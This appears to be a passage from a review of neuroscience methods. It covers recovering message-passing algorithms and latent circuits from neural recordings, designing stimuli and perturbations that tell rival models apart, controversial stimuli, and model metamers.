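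(0.5 + 0.8)/(1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.93

Swapping the two areas' memories gives the same result, so residuals from the recorded area alone cannot show which area has the longer memory. Similarly, in simulations by Galgali and colleagues, an input area with rotating dynamics produced rotating residuals in an area with no rotation of its own.

Persistent fluctuations in the input made activity seem to last longer than it did, so they are unlikely to explain why the prefrontal residuals decayed. Apparent instability would be much weaker evidence about the recorded area's dynamics than this decay is, because in one simulation the residuals briefly seemed to grow just after a fluctuating input began, even though the recorded area was stable throughout.

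## A complete case: recovering a message-passing algorithm from a simulated brain

Raju and colleagues faced most of these problems at once, in a system whose computation they knew. They built a simulated brain that runs a message-passing algorithm, took noisy recordings of its activity, and tried to recover the algorithm from the recordings and the inputs. The algorithm's variables were spread across 500 neurons, so no single neuron corresponded to any one variable.

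### The algorithm and the network

The simulated brain estimates the state of a world with ten features, each either present or absent. The latent variable xᵢ is the estimated probability that feature i is present, given the input. A positive coupling Jᵢⱼ makes features i and j tend to occur together, and a negative one makes them tend to exclude each other. About half of the couplings are zero, so those pairs of features do not interact directly.

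Calculating the exact probability of one feature means adding up the probabilities of every combination of the others. With ten features there are only 512 such combinations, but the number doubles with each extra feature. Approximate algorithms avoid the sum by repeatedly updating each estimate from the others. Raju and colleagues chose one based on the TAP equation, which the physicists Thouless, Anderson and Palmer derived to describe disordered materials. Each step of it is

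xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − λ) xᵢ(t) + λ sigmoid(sum over j of M(xᵢ, xⱼ, Jᵢⱼ) + dᵢ(t)) + process noise

The drive dᵢ is a weighted sum of the ten inputs. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts any number z into a value between 0 and 1. The update rate λ determines how far xᵢ moves towards this new value, and at λ = 1 it moves all the way. The message function M is the same for every pair of variables:

M(xᵢ, xⱼ, J) = 2J xⱼ + 4J² (1 − 2xᵢ) xⱼ (1 − xⱼ)

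The first term passes on the estimate for feature j, weighted by the coupling. The second corrects for the fact that xⱼ partly reflects messages from i. Suppose J = 0.5 and xⱼ = 0.8, so the first term is 0.8. If xᵢ is 0.9, the second term is −0.128 and the message is 0.672. If xᵢ is 0.1, the second term is +0.128 and the message is 0.928. In both cases the correction pulls xᵢ back towards 0.5. Plain mean-field inference, a simpler algorithm, lacks this correction, so to tell the two algorithms apart, we need to find out whether the second term exists.

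None of this is visible in the network, which has two layers of units with recurrent connections. Raju and colleagues trained it until the activity of its 500 output units closely matched a random weighted sum of the ten latent variables. They recorded only those units, not the 1,000 in the other layer.

The missing layer did little harm because the recorded units together encode all ten variables, and the algorithm's next step depends only on those variables and the input. In a redundant code like this one, recording more neurons mainly reduces noise. The partial recordings in the previous section caused more trouble because they left out activity that the next step depended on.

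### Fitting the model

The analysis started with a good deal of information. Raju and colleagues assumed that the encoding was linear, that each variable adds up its messages and passes the sum through a sigmoid, and that the noise was Gaussian with a known covariance. They wrote the unknown message function as a sum of terms of the form

G Jᵃ xᵢᵇ xⱼᶜ

where each of the powers a, b and c is 0, 1 or 2. This gives 27 coefficients G, of which only five are nonzero in the true function. The analysis also had to find 5,000 encoding weights, 100 input weights and 55 couplings, ten of them between a variable and itself.

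Independent component analysis (ICA) gave the first estimate of the encoding, using 2,000 sequences of 25 time steps. The latent variables are probabilities, so they lie between 0 and 1. When they vary over that whole range, the population's activity fills a ten-dimensional box whose edges give the encoding weights.

Next, Raju and colleagues alternated between estimating the latent variables and improving the parameters, a procedure called expectation maximization. For the latent variables they used a particle filter, which maintains 100 guesses, or particles, about the current state. At each time step it does the following:

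1. It moves each particle to a new state, using the current estimate of the algorithm together with the new recording.
2. It gives more weight to particles whose previous state predicted the new recording well.
3. If a few particles have most of the weight, so that the effective number falls below 50, it replaces the unlikely particles with copies of the likely ones.

The surviving particles represent plausible histories of the latent variables. The algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make these histories and the recordings more probable, and repeats the cycle. Raju and colleagues ran 25,000 cycles, each on four sequences drawn from a set of 25,000. Expectation maximization can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the first estimate from ICA matters a lot.

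They estimated the number of latent variables by repeating the fit with different numbers and comparing how probable each fitted model made new recordings. The correct number, ten, gave the highest probability. The probability of new recordings is a safer criterion than the share of variance explained, because a latent variable can matter to the algorithm without contributing much variance.

With ten variables, the fitted model accurately recovered the latent variables, even for new inputs. It also recovered the encoding and input weights and predicted the neural activity very well. But its couplings and message coefficients were wrong, and a researcher could not have detected this from the model's predictions alone.

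Raju and colleagues corrected these errors by looking for the smallest set of message terms that explained the recovered latent variables. They removed the least useful term, refitted the couplings and the remaining coefficients, and repeated this until removing another term no longer helped. The final couplings and coefficients closely matched the true ones, and the small remaining discrepancy in the coefficients had no appreciable effect on the latent variables.

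Raju and colleagues made the search for a small set of terms easier by first excluding the three terms containing both xᵢ² and xⱼ², which caused one of the main ambiguities. The exclusion was harmless here because the true message function has no such terms, but someone studying a real brain could not know that in advance. The preference for few terms also suits the TAP equation, which needs only five. If the true function needed many small terms, the same procedure might remove some of them.

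It also took a lot of data, with 625,000 time steps across the 25,000 sequences. If each step lasts 100 milliseconds, about the time window that Raju and colleagues suggest for such a code, collecting this much data would require recording from the same neurons for more than 17 hours.

### Why the couplings and coefficients can trade off

The simplest ambiguity between couplings and coefficients is one of scale. If we multiply every coupling J by a number β and divide each coefficient G by βᵃ, where a is the power of J in its term, every message stays the same. The table shows the result for β = 2.

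| Term | True coefficient | Coefficient after doubling every coupling |
|---|---|---|
| J xⱼ | 2 | 1 |
| J² xⱼ | 4 | 1 |
| J² xⱼ² | −4 | −1 |
| J² xᵢ xⱼ | −8 | −2 |
| J² xᵢ xⱼ² | 8 | 2 |

In the earlier example, with xᵢ = 0.9, xⱼ = 0.8 and J = 0.5, the message was 0.672. With J = 1 and the new coefficients, the first term is 0.8 and the other four add up to −0.128, so the message is again 0.672. We cannot tell from any input or recording which set of numbers the brain uses. In statistical physics terms, the change raises the interaction energy and the temperature together.

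The scale β can also be negative. Setting β = −1 flips the sign of every coupling and of the coefficient of J xⱼ, but leaves the four coefficients with J² unchanged. A researcher who did not fix the sign might report that two features exclude each other when they actually tend to occur together.

The equation has five terms whatever the value of β, so counting terms cannot determine the scale. A researcher can either adopt a convention, such as setting the coefficient of J xⱼ to 2, or report only quantities that do not depend on β. One such quantity is the coefficient of J² xⱼ divided by the square of the coefficient of J xⱼ. It is 4/2² = 1 for the true coefficients and 1/1² = 1 for the rescaled ones, but would be 0 for plain mean-field inference. The researcher can therefore identify which of the two algorithms is being used without knowing the strength of the couplings, which remains unidentifiable.

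More flexible message functions would create further ambiguities. If M can be any function, for example, cubing every coupling leaves the messages unchanged as long as M takes the cube root first. Raju and colleagues suggest requiring the messages to vary smoothly with the coupling, which rules out some of these alternatives but not all.

### Choosing the strength of the input

The TAP equation treats the input as constant, and under a constant input the latent variables settle. We can learn little from settled values about the updates that produced them, as in the one-variable system at the start, so Raju and colleagues used changing inputs. Each input took a new random value every two to five time steps, and they smoothed the jumps between values. A gain set the typical strength of the inputs relative to the couplings.

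They compared three ranges of gain and checked how well the analysis recovered the encoding and the latent variables:

- Low gain kept the latent variables in a small part of their range. The activity never reached the edges of the box, so ICA estimated the encoding badly. The later fitting then settled on a wrong mixture of the variables.
- Gains between 20 and 25 spread the latent variables fairly evenly between 0 and 1. ICA gave a good first estimate, and the later fitting found the correct encoding and latent variables.
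- High gain pushed the latent variables towards 0 or 1 much of the time. ICA then made large errors in several dimensions, and the later fitting did not correct them.

The failure at high gain is harder to explain than the failure at low gain, because a variable that switches between 0 and 1 has a very non-Gaussian distribution, which should help ICA. Some variables may stay near one extreme for most of the recording and so vary too little for their weights to be estimated well.

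Raju and colleagues used gains from 5 to 25 for the recovery described above. The strong inputs help find the encoding, while the weaker ones let the messages affect the estimates. However, the three-way comparison covered only the encoding and latent variables, not the couplings or message function, so the argument for including weaker inputs rests mainly on how the sigmoid works.

At a drive of zero, a message of 0.5 raises the sigmoid from 0.5 to 0.622, a change of 0.12. At a drive of 6, the same message raises it from 0.9975 to 0.9985, a change of only 0.001. Whether a researcher can detect such a change depends on the noise. Raju and colleagues set the measurement-noise variance to 0.08 for each neuron, and the following calculation takes the variance of the encoding weights to be 1.5. If the noise is independent between neurons, the best estimate of one latent variable from 500 neurons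 has an error variance of about

0.08 / (500 × 1.5) = 0.00011

This is a standard error of about 0.01 at each time step. The message's effect is 12 times this error at zero drive and a tenth of it at a drive of 6. The table gives the number of time steps needed for the effect to be two standard errors from zero, assuming an update rate of 1 and only measurement noise.

| Drive | Effect of a message of 0.5 | Steps with 500 neurons | Steps with 50 neurons |
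|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.0070 | 9 | 90 |
| 6 | 0.0010 | 450 | 4,500 |

A lower update rate makes every effect smaller. At λ = 0.5 the effects are half as large, so detecting the weak ones takes four times as many steps.

Inputs that are too weak hide a different part of the message. The correction term contains xⱼ(1 − xⱼ), which is 0.25 at xⱼ = 0.5 and 0.24 at xⱼ = 0.6, but only 0.09 at xⱼ = 0.9. If the inputs keep xⱼ between 0.5 and 0.6, this factor is almost constant, and the analysis cannot detect that the message depends nonlinearly on xⱼ. With J = 0.5 and xᵢ = 0.4, the change in the correction over that range alters the sigmoid by at most 0.0005, a twentieth of the standard error.

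The simulated recordings were also unusually clean. If the ten latent variables are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, each neuron's signal has an average variance of 1.25, about 16 times that of the noise. In the previous section's noise ceiling example, the neuron's noise variance was three times its signal variance. With that ratio, the standard error of each latent variable would be 0.07 instead of 0.01. A message at zero drive would still be detectable in two time steps, but detecting one at a drive of 6 would take more than 20,000. Noise shared between neurons could make detection even harder.

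### Evidence from a shared rule

A shared message function makes up for some of this noise. Suppose an experiment produced only 100 sequences of 15 time steps, 1/400 of the data Raju and colleagues used for the main fit. A generic model would have to estimate a separate function from these data for each of the 90 directed connections between different variables.

About half of the 90 connections have a coupling of zero and provide no information about the terms that contain J. If the other 45 were independent and equally informative, pooling them over 1,500 time steps would constrain the shared function as well as 67,500 time steps would constrain a function fitted to a single connection. In practice the gain is smaller, because the connections differ in strength and the analysis also has to estimate the couplings.

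In a real brain the rule may differ from one connection to another, much as normalization differs between layers of V1. Raju and colleagues suggest testing for a shared rule in real data by comparing their model with versions that lack a shared message function. With little data, the shared-rule model might predict better even if the rule is only approximately shared, because the separate functions would fit the noise. Longer recordings make the comparison more informative, since a generic model that contains the shared rule as a special case should eventually predict new data at least as well.

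### Limits of the demonstration

The main weakness is that the true algorithm belonged to the family that the analysis searched. The simulated brain had a linear encoding, a sigmoid update and a message function made of the permitted terms. The match was not perfect, because the trained network followed the algorithm only approximately and Raju and colleagues added some process noise. The test still shows that the analysis can find a message-passing algorithm when one is there, but not how often it would report one in a network that computes in some other way.

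Raju and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and discuss most of its assumptions themselves:

- **Features that are present or absent.** Binary variables can approximate any graphical model, but the interactions might become unduly complex. Raju and colleagues expect that their approach can be extended to continuous variables, interactions among more than two variables, and causal models in which influence has a direction.
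- **A world that does not change.** The inputs varied over time, but the algorithm treats each change as noise in its evidence about a fixed world. A brain that predicts what will happen next would need a model with links between time steps.
- **Known noise.** The researchers supplied the covariance of the measurement noise. They point out that one could estimate it by holding the input constant until the latent variables settle and measuring the remaining variation. This would also include some process noise, which was very small in the simulation but may not be in a brain.
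- **Randomness as a nuisance.** In some theories the brain represents uncertainty through random fluctuations in its activity. The analysis would have to treat those fluctuations as part of the algorithm instead of averaging them away.

They did not vary the measurement noise, so it is unclear how much noise would make the recovery fail. For real brains, they recommend recording many neurons' responses to the same stimuli over a long period. They also prefer fast methods such as electrodes to calcium imaging, which could blur successive messages together.

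Behaviour could also test the hypothesis, because message passing produces characteristic errors. Suppose three features form a ring and six features form a larger one, with each feature coupled to its two neighbours at the same strength. If every feature receives the same input and all estimates start at the same value, each feature receives the same two messages in both rings. The algorithm therefore gives the same answer for both, although the true probabilities can differ. Another error, mentioned by Raju and colleagues, is counting the same evidence more than once. If an animal made such errors in a suitable task, that would support the hypothesis independently of the fit to its neural activity.

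### Latent circuit inference in monkeys

A related method has already been applied to real recordings. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, studied a task in which a monkey sees moving, coloured dots. A cue tells it whether to respond to the motion or the colour, and it has to ignore the other feature. Their model explains the activity of hundreds of neurons with a small circuit:

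y = Q x

rate of change of x = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)

z = w_out x

Here y is the neural activity, x the activity of the circuit's nodes, u the task inputs and z the choice. Q is the encoding, and f sets negative values to zero. The analysis fits the neural activity and the choices together, so the circuit also has to perform the task.

The circuit has eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. Each node's input or output determines its identity, which removes much of the freedom to change coordinates that affected the linear systems discussed earlier. The model is also simpler than that of Raju and colleagues. Every node follows the same rule, a weighted sum passed through f. The researchers choose this rule in advance and infer which nodes influence which, while Raju and colleagues infer the rule as well.

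Langdon and Engel first tested the method on artificial networks of 50 units trained on the same task. The fitted circuit accounted for 96 percent of the variance in one network's activity on test data. In this circuit, each context node inhibits the sensory nodes that are irrelevant in that context, so the motion context suppresses colour. Because they knew the network's connections, W, they could check the result directly. If the circuit is correct, then

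QᵀWQ = w_rec

at least approximately. The analysis had never seen W, yet the two sides had a correlation of 0.89.

The same relation converts a change in one circuit connection into changes to the network's connections. Suppose unit k has a weight of 0.3 on a colour node and unit l has a weight of 0.2 on a context node. To strengthen the circuit's connection from the context node to the colour node by 1, the experimenter adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the network's connection from l to k, and does the same for every other pair of units using their own weights. When Langdon and Engel weakened the inhibition from the motion context to colour in this way, the network began to respond to colour when it should have ignored it, as the circuit predicted.

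They then trained 200 networks and fitted the circuit to each one 100 times from different starting points. The ten best fits to each network had very similar connections, with an average correlation of 0.98. Fits to different networks varied about four times as much and formed three groups, but all of them inhibited the irrelevant feature. The agreement between fits to the same network suggests that the data determine the circuit within this class of models, though a different class might fit equally well.

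Nobody knows the right shape of f for a brain, but Langdon and Engel found that it made little difference when the function in the circuit didn't match the smoother one in the network. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* applies the method to other artificial networks and avoids the mismatch by using each network's own function, which is not possible with a brain.

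For the monkeys, Langdon and Engel used recordings of 727 and 574 neurons from the prefrontal cortex. They again found that context suppressed the irrelevant feature. Earlier analyses of the same recordings, which used regression to look for activity patterns that correlate with motion or colour, had found almost no suppression. When Langdon and Engel removed the connections between the nodes of their circuit, they got much the same result as those analyses. Whether the irrelevant feature seems to be suppressed therefore depends on the model used to analyse the data.

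The artificial networks can help decide between the two views. A decoder trained to read the motion from a network did so equally well in both contexts. But stimulating the network along the decoder's pattern had little effect on its choices, whereas equally strong stimulation along the circuit's motion pattern shifted them. The decoder was therefore reading information about motion that the network hardly used.

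Langdon and Engel could not stimulate the monkeys' neurons in this way, so they examined the monkeys' mistakes. If suppressing the irrelevant feature prevents errors, suppression should be weaker when the monkey chooses wrongly. On trials where motion and colour indicated opposite choices, they found weaker suppression when the monkey made an error, in both monkeys and both contexts. This supports the circuit, but a lapse of attention could cause both the error and the weaker suppression.

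The circuit also describes only a small part of the recorded activity. Its patterns contain 11 percent of the total variance in one monkey and 7 percent in the other, and it explains 88 and 76 percent of the variance within those patterns, or roughly 10 and 5 percent of the total. Langdon and Engel note that such a share is typical of task-related activity in this area, but other influences on the same neurons could account for much of the remaining variance.

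The model receives the same motion and colour signals in both contexts, so it can only reproduce suppression through inhibition between its nodes. If another brain area had already weakened the irrelevant signal before it reached the prefrontal cortex, the fitted circuit could still contain inhibitory connections from the context nodes. The recordings were averaged over trials of the same condition, so they lack the trial-to-trial deviations that Galgali and colleagues used to separate recurrent dynamics from input. Stimulating the prefrontal context pattern during the task would test the inhibition more directly. If the circuit is right, the response to the irrelevant feature should then fall even if the signals from other areas stay the same.

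## Choosing stimuli and perturbations that separate the rivals

The best stimulus for estimating a model's constants may be useless for comparing that model with a rival. In the earlier grating example, a contrast of 0.2 was best for estimating σ², but no grating shown alone could distinguish pooled division from self-saturation.

### Refitting the competitor

Choosing the stimulus for which two models' predictions differ most does not separate them if one model has constants that can be adjusted to remove the difference. Suppose the rival to the normalized neuron, r = c²/(0.04 + c²), is an unnormalized one, r = g c², whose gain g is unknown. With g set to 25, as in the earlier example, the predictions differ most at full contrast, where they are 0.96 and 25. But a recorded response of 0.96 there does not rule out the unnormalized model, because g could be 0.96.

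A better rule refits the competitor before measuring the difference:

1. Pick a possible set of stimuli and calculate model A's predictions for it.
2. Refit all the constants of model B to those predictions.
3. Square the differences that remain, divide each by the noise variance and add them up.

The best set has the largest total, a criterion statisticians call T-optimality. The table applies this criterion to four pairs of contrasts. The last column gives the approximate number of trials needed at each contrast to reduce the error rate to 5 percent, if the noise on one trial has a standard deviation of 0.5.

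| Contrasts | Squared difference with g = 25 | Squared difference after refitting g | Trials at each contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 1,156 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 510 |
| 0.2 and 1.0 | 578 | 0.21 | 13 |
| 0.4 and 1.0 | 588 | 0.41 | 7 |

The best of these pairs does not include 0.2, the most informative contrast for estimating σ².

The researcher does not know which model is true, so they should also run the calculation with B as the truth and A refitted. If the neuron is unnormalized, the normalization model can match it as closely as one likes by making both σ and the maximum response very large. No stimulus can then rule out normalization, and the researcher can conclude only that σ must be far above the contrasts tested.

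### Noise levels in models of perception

Sometimes new stimulus values do not help, and the experimenter has to vary the noise instead. An earlier section described people who underestimate time intervals, either because they expect short intervals or because they mind overestimates more than underestimates. Suppose two people judge intervals relative to a reference length. Both have a Gaussian prior with a variance of 1, and their measurements m have a noise variance of 1.

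The first person's prior has a mean of −1, and errors in either direction are penalized equally. The best estimate is halfway between the measurement m and the prior mean, or 0.5m − 0.5. The second person's prior has a mean of 0, but an overestimate is penalized about three times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. This makes the best estimate roughly the 24th percentile of the person's posterior, which is also 0.5m − 0.5. Because the two estimates match for every measurement, no choice of interval can distinguish the two people.

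Tripling the noise variance separates the two people's estimates. Both people now rely less on the measurement m, but the first person's estimate becomes 0.25m − 0.75 and the second's becomes 0.25m − 0.61. They differ because the shift caused by the prior grows faster with the noise than the shift caused by the unequal costs.

Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, report that this confusion between prior and loss function can arise whenever the loss function is unknown. If it is known, their theory guarantees that the prior and the sensory encoding are identifiable under broad conditions. If it is unknown, responses at several noise levels resolve the confusion, and the experimenter can vary the noise either in the stimulus or inside the observer. The example also assumes that observers know how noisy their own measurements are. If they misjudge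 the noise, the researcher has another unknown to estimate.

The problem is less serious in some tasks. Acerbi and colleagues found that estimates of people's internal representations were fairly robust in a speed-perception task with a prior that favoured slow speeds.

### Choosing each stimulus after the last response

Recording time can be very short. A retina outside the animal survives for six hours at best, according to Bagherian (2021), in *Artificial Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification of Neuronal Microcircuits*. An adaptive experiment saves time by using the responses so far to choose the next stimulus:

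1. Give each candidate a starting probability, such as 0.5 for each of two.
2. For every available stimulus, calculate how probable each response is under each candidate, averaging over the plausible values of the candidate's constants.
3. Calculate how much the response to each stimulus would reduce the uncertainty about the candidates on average, and show the stimulus with the largest reduction.
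4. Multiply each candidate's probability by the probability it gave to the observed response, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Update the plausible constants as well.
5. Repeat from step 2 until one candidate is probable enough or the time runs out.

Suppose a neuron either fires or stays silent on each trial. For one stimulus, candidate A predicts a firing probability of 0.9 and candidate B predicts 0.2. For another, they predict 0.6 and 0.5. If the candidates start out equally probable, one trial with the first stimulus reduces the uncertainty about which is correct by 0.40 bits on average, and one trial with the second reduces it by 0.007. The first stimulus is therefore more than 50 times as informative per trial. If the neuron fires in response to it, A's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82.

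This procedure assumes that one of the candidates is true. Suppose both are wrong and the neuron fires with probability 0.7. In a typical run of 100 trials it fires 70 times, and the odds in favour of A rise to more than a billion billion to one. Yet A predicts about 90 firings with a standard deviation of 3, so the same data also rule out A. The adaptive procedure would not detect this, because it compares the candidates only with each other. It may also avoid stimuli on which both fail in the same way, since these do not help to choose between them. The researcher should therefore check the winner's predictions directly and reserve some trials for randomly chosen stimuli.

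Adaptive choice can also make the stimuli too similar. Bagherian simulated several methods that fit a network to a retinal circuit while choosing its stimuli. One method took the stimuli whose responses the network predicted worst and made small random changes to them. It recovered the circuit less well than random stimuli did, probably because the new stimuli were too similar. Another method searched for stimuli that maximized the cell's firing. It converged on one high-contrast pattern and failed to recover the constants of a circuit with only four unknowns, although random flicker had recovered them almost perfectly.

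A third method worked slightly better than random stimuli. It repeated the stimuli with the largest errors but kept adding new ones from a mixture of moving patterns and random flicker. While the fitting was still removing unnecessary connections, about 80 percent of the stimuli it chose were moving patterns. Later, when only the strengths of the remaining connections were changing, about 80 percent were flicker. Moving patterns were therefore more useful for finding which connections exist, and flicker was more useful for measuring their strength.

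### Hypotheses about retinal circuits

The thesis also proposes a way to separate two specific circuit hypotheses, which is to start from any stimulus and adjust it step by step to increase the squared difference between the two circuits' outputs. Bagherian did not test this method. Because it holds both circuits' weights fixed, it could lead to the problem described above, a stimulus whose predicted difference disappears once the weights are refitted. Refitting both circuits after every few steps of the search would prevent this.

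*Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues, 2021) compares four hypotheses about the inputs to alpha ganglion cells, a group of output neurons in the mouse retina. In three of them, the first layer of the circuit contains linear units, nonlinear units or both. In the fourth, called push-pull, some nonlinear units excite the cell while others inhibit it through an intermediate unit. The researchers built one network that contained the connections of all four, with 417 free parameters. Fitting then removed the unnecessary connections. In simulations, this method found the correct circuit each time.

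The choice of images mattered when data were scarce. For a simpler simulated circuit with 36 connections, the researchers needed about 400 random checkerboards or 630 natural photographs to reach a score of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match between fitted and true weights. Prior knowledge mattered even more, because they could not recover the weights without specifying which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory.

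They then showed random movies to real retinas. For all 14 cells of the best-sampled type, the fits gave a hybrid that was not among the four hypotheses. It included the push-pull arrangement that earlier experiments had supported, along with excitation from linear units. An analysis limited to those four hypotheses would have missed it. However, the hybrid may be incomplete. According to Bagherian's thesis, the fitted networks explained about 60 to 90 percent of the variance, and the circuit could have feedback that the model left out.

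### Stimuli on which neural networks disagree

Deep neural networks are harder to compare because they have so many parameters. Two networks that classify photographs accurately will usually give new photographs the same labels, even if they use different features. To test networks as models of human vision, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) therefore created images that the networks classify differently, which they called *controversial stimuli*.

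For each pair of networks, the researchers chose two categories, such as the digits 3 and 7. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until network A detected a 7 but no 3 and network B detected a 3 but no 7. An image's score is the smallest of four probabilities: A's for the presence of a 7 and the absence of a 3, and B's for the presence of a 3 and the absence of a 7. If these are 0.95, 0.98, 0.80 and 0.90, the score is 0.80, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.75. Because the networks disagree about such an image, at least one of them must also disagree with a person's judgment of it.

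Golan and colleagues first compared nine networks that recognize handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how probable each digit was in 100 ordinary images and 720 controversial ones, 20 for each of the 36 pairs of networks. The network that best predicted these ratings recognizes a digit by modelling how images of each digit arise. In a second experiment, with seven object-recognition networks and 60 people, the best network modelled both the distribution of images and their categories.

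Neither winner can be the true model, because no network in either experiment reached the noise ceiling. On the ordinary images alone, other networks did better than both winners. Golan and colleagues considered the adaptive approach above ideal but hard to apply to deep networks without strong assumptions. Their simpler score does not require one of the networks to be right, and the noise ceiling shows when none of them is.

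Later work extended the approach from behaviour to brain recordings, where one stimulus set has to work for thousands of responses at once. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025) compared two speech-recognition networks as models of human auditory cortex, one with ordinary training and one also trained to resist small input changes designed to fool it. The networks predicted brain scans equally well for natural sounds because their predictions were almost the same.

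The researchers then synthesized sounds to make the covariance between the networks' predictions zero and the variance of each network's predictions large compared with the scanner noise. In six new listeners, the robust network predicted responses to these sounds slightly better than responses to natural sounds, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Both models used weights fitted to natural sounds, so this result rules out the ordinary network only with those weights. A researcher could test whether other weights would improve its predictions by refitting them to responses to some of the new sounds and predicting responses to the rest.

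*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) studied the visual system using image changes that were mostly too small for people to notice. It found brain-like coding directions in robust models but not in standard ones. However, the effects of such small changes on real brain responses are unknown.

Human judgements of faces show how much a comparison between models can depend on the kind of stimulus. *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks with the same architecture but different training. In total, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different they looked. No two networks differed significantly in how well they predicted the judgements for random pairs of computer-generated frontal faces, but controversial pairs of the same kind of face separated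 several of the networks.

When the faces also varied in pose, random pairs already revealed some differences between the networks, and controversial pairs enlarged them. A network trained to infer a face's shape, texture and lighting outperformed one trained to reconstruct the image by 0.07 on random pairs and 0.31 on controversial pairs, measured on a transformed correlation scale. With photorealistic faces, a network trained to identify people from real photographs beat all the others, even on random pairs. Controversial stimuli can make a comparison more sensitive, but the result may not hold for other kinds of faces.

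### Stimuli that a model treats as the same

A researcher can also test a single model without comparing it to a rival, by looking for model metamers, which are different stimuli that produce the same response in the model. If people or neurons respond differently to two of these stimuli, the model is missing a distinction that they make.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers by recording a network's activations at one stage for a natural image or sound, then adjusting random noise until it produced nearly the same activations there. All later stages then match too, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the original. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should recognize the metamer too.

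In tests of ten standard vision networks, people could usually recognize metamers from early stages, but their accuracy fell to near chance for metamers from the latest stages. Many of those late-stage images looked like noise. Two speech-recognition networks gave similar results. Other networks also usually failed to recognize the late-stage metamers of a standard network. Much of what each network ignores is therefore particular to that network.

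Conventional scores largely did not reveal these failures. Across 26 vision networks, how well people recognized a network's metamers did not correlate significantly with how well the network predicted activity in any of four visual areas. Training the networks to resist small adversarial changes made the metamers more recognizable, though still less so than natural images.

Feather and colleagues point out that passing this test means little. A model that copies its input unchanged passes without explaining any perception, because its only metamer is the original. Failing shows that the model's representation cannot account for recognition by itself, but the brain may still contain that representation. The method needs access to all of a model's activations, so researchers cannot generate a brain's metamers in the same way. *MAME* describes an alternative that uses people's perceptual responses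 to explore metamers adaptively.

### Hidden correlations between stimuli

Researchers often compare a model with a brain using representational similarity analysis (RSA). They measure how different the brain's activity patterns are for every pair of stimuli, do the same for the model, and correlate the two sets of distances. This avoids matching individual neurons to model units, but a confound in the stimuli can make different computations look the same.

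Suppose one system represents only an object's size and another only its brightness. The experiment uses four objects with sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8 and brightnesses 10, 20, 40 and 80. Every distance between two objects in the second system is ten times the corresponding distance in the first, so the two systems' tables of pairwise distances have a correlation of 1. The correlation is still 1 if the brightnesses are 80, 70, 50 and 10, making the largest object the darkest, because the distances are unchanged. Showing all 16 combinations of the four sizes and four brightnesses lowers the correlation to about −0.1.

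Marin Dujmović and colleagues have demonstrated that when features vary together across stimuli, systems that use different features can produce very similar patterns of distances. Guo and colleagues point out that two faces that differ in identity, sex or overall shape usually also differ in colour and texture, so models that use either kind of feature predict similar distances. Showing the two faces from different viewpoints helps, because it changes many low-level features without changing identity.

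Image generators can now produce controlled stimuli for this purpose. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) presents a system that takes a concept such as a human face and creates images that separate the concept from features that usually accompany it. A model then predicts the brain's responses to those images. Any confound the model learned from its original data may affect these predictions. Measuring the brain's actual responses to some of the images would test for this.

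### What only a perturbation can reveal

Even an ideal stimulus leaves some rivals indistinguishable. Suppose an input reaches one recorded unit after one time step and another after two:

x₁(t+1) = u(t)

x₂(t+2) = u(t)

Unit 1 might drive unit 2, or an unrecorded relay might carry the input to unit 2 while unit 1 has no effect on it. Both explanations predict the same activations for every input. If the experimenter sets unit 1's activation, x₁, to 1 without any input, unit 2 responds at the next step only if unit 1 drives it. In a brain, random fluctuations in unit 1 could also distinguish the two explanations, but many artificial networks have no such fluctuations.

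Experiments on the motor cortex of mice show how two perturbations can separate hypotheses that one alone cannot. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain have activity that predicts the movement. Hu and colleagues describe experiments to test whether each side maintains this activity alone or the two sides support each other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the pattern it would otherwise have had, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the wait ended. This suggests that either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

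Perturbation results can also be misleading. In zebra finches, briefly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing immediately, but birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect arises partly because the sudden change disrupts other areas. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. To show what it does, they recommend predicting where and when an effect should appear and which quantities should stay the same.

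Experimenters can use light to stimulate chosen groups of individual neurons while recording the whole population. In a population of 500 neurons, there are more than 10²⁰ possible groups of 10. *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (Wagenmaker, Mi et al., 2024) describes a method for choosing the groups that best inform a model of the dynamics. The method assumes that the interactions between neurons depend on only a few patterns of population activity.

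Suppose the dynamics depend on two patterns, the total activity of all the neurons and the difference in activity between two halves of the population. Stimulating ten randomly chosen neurons excites the total by 10 units but the difference by only about √10, or 3, because neurons from the two halves mostly cancel. Since information grows with the square of the excitation, each trial gives about a tenth as much information about the difference. Stimulating ten neurons from one half, and alternating between the halves, excites both patterns by 10 units. Using data from mouse motor cortex and simulations, Wagenmaker and colleagues found that choosing which neurons to stimulate, instead of picking them at random, in some cases halved the data needed to reach a given accuracy of prediction.

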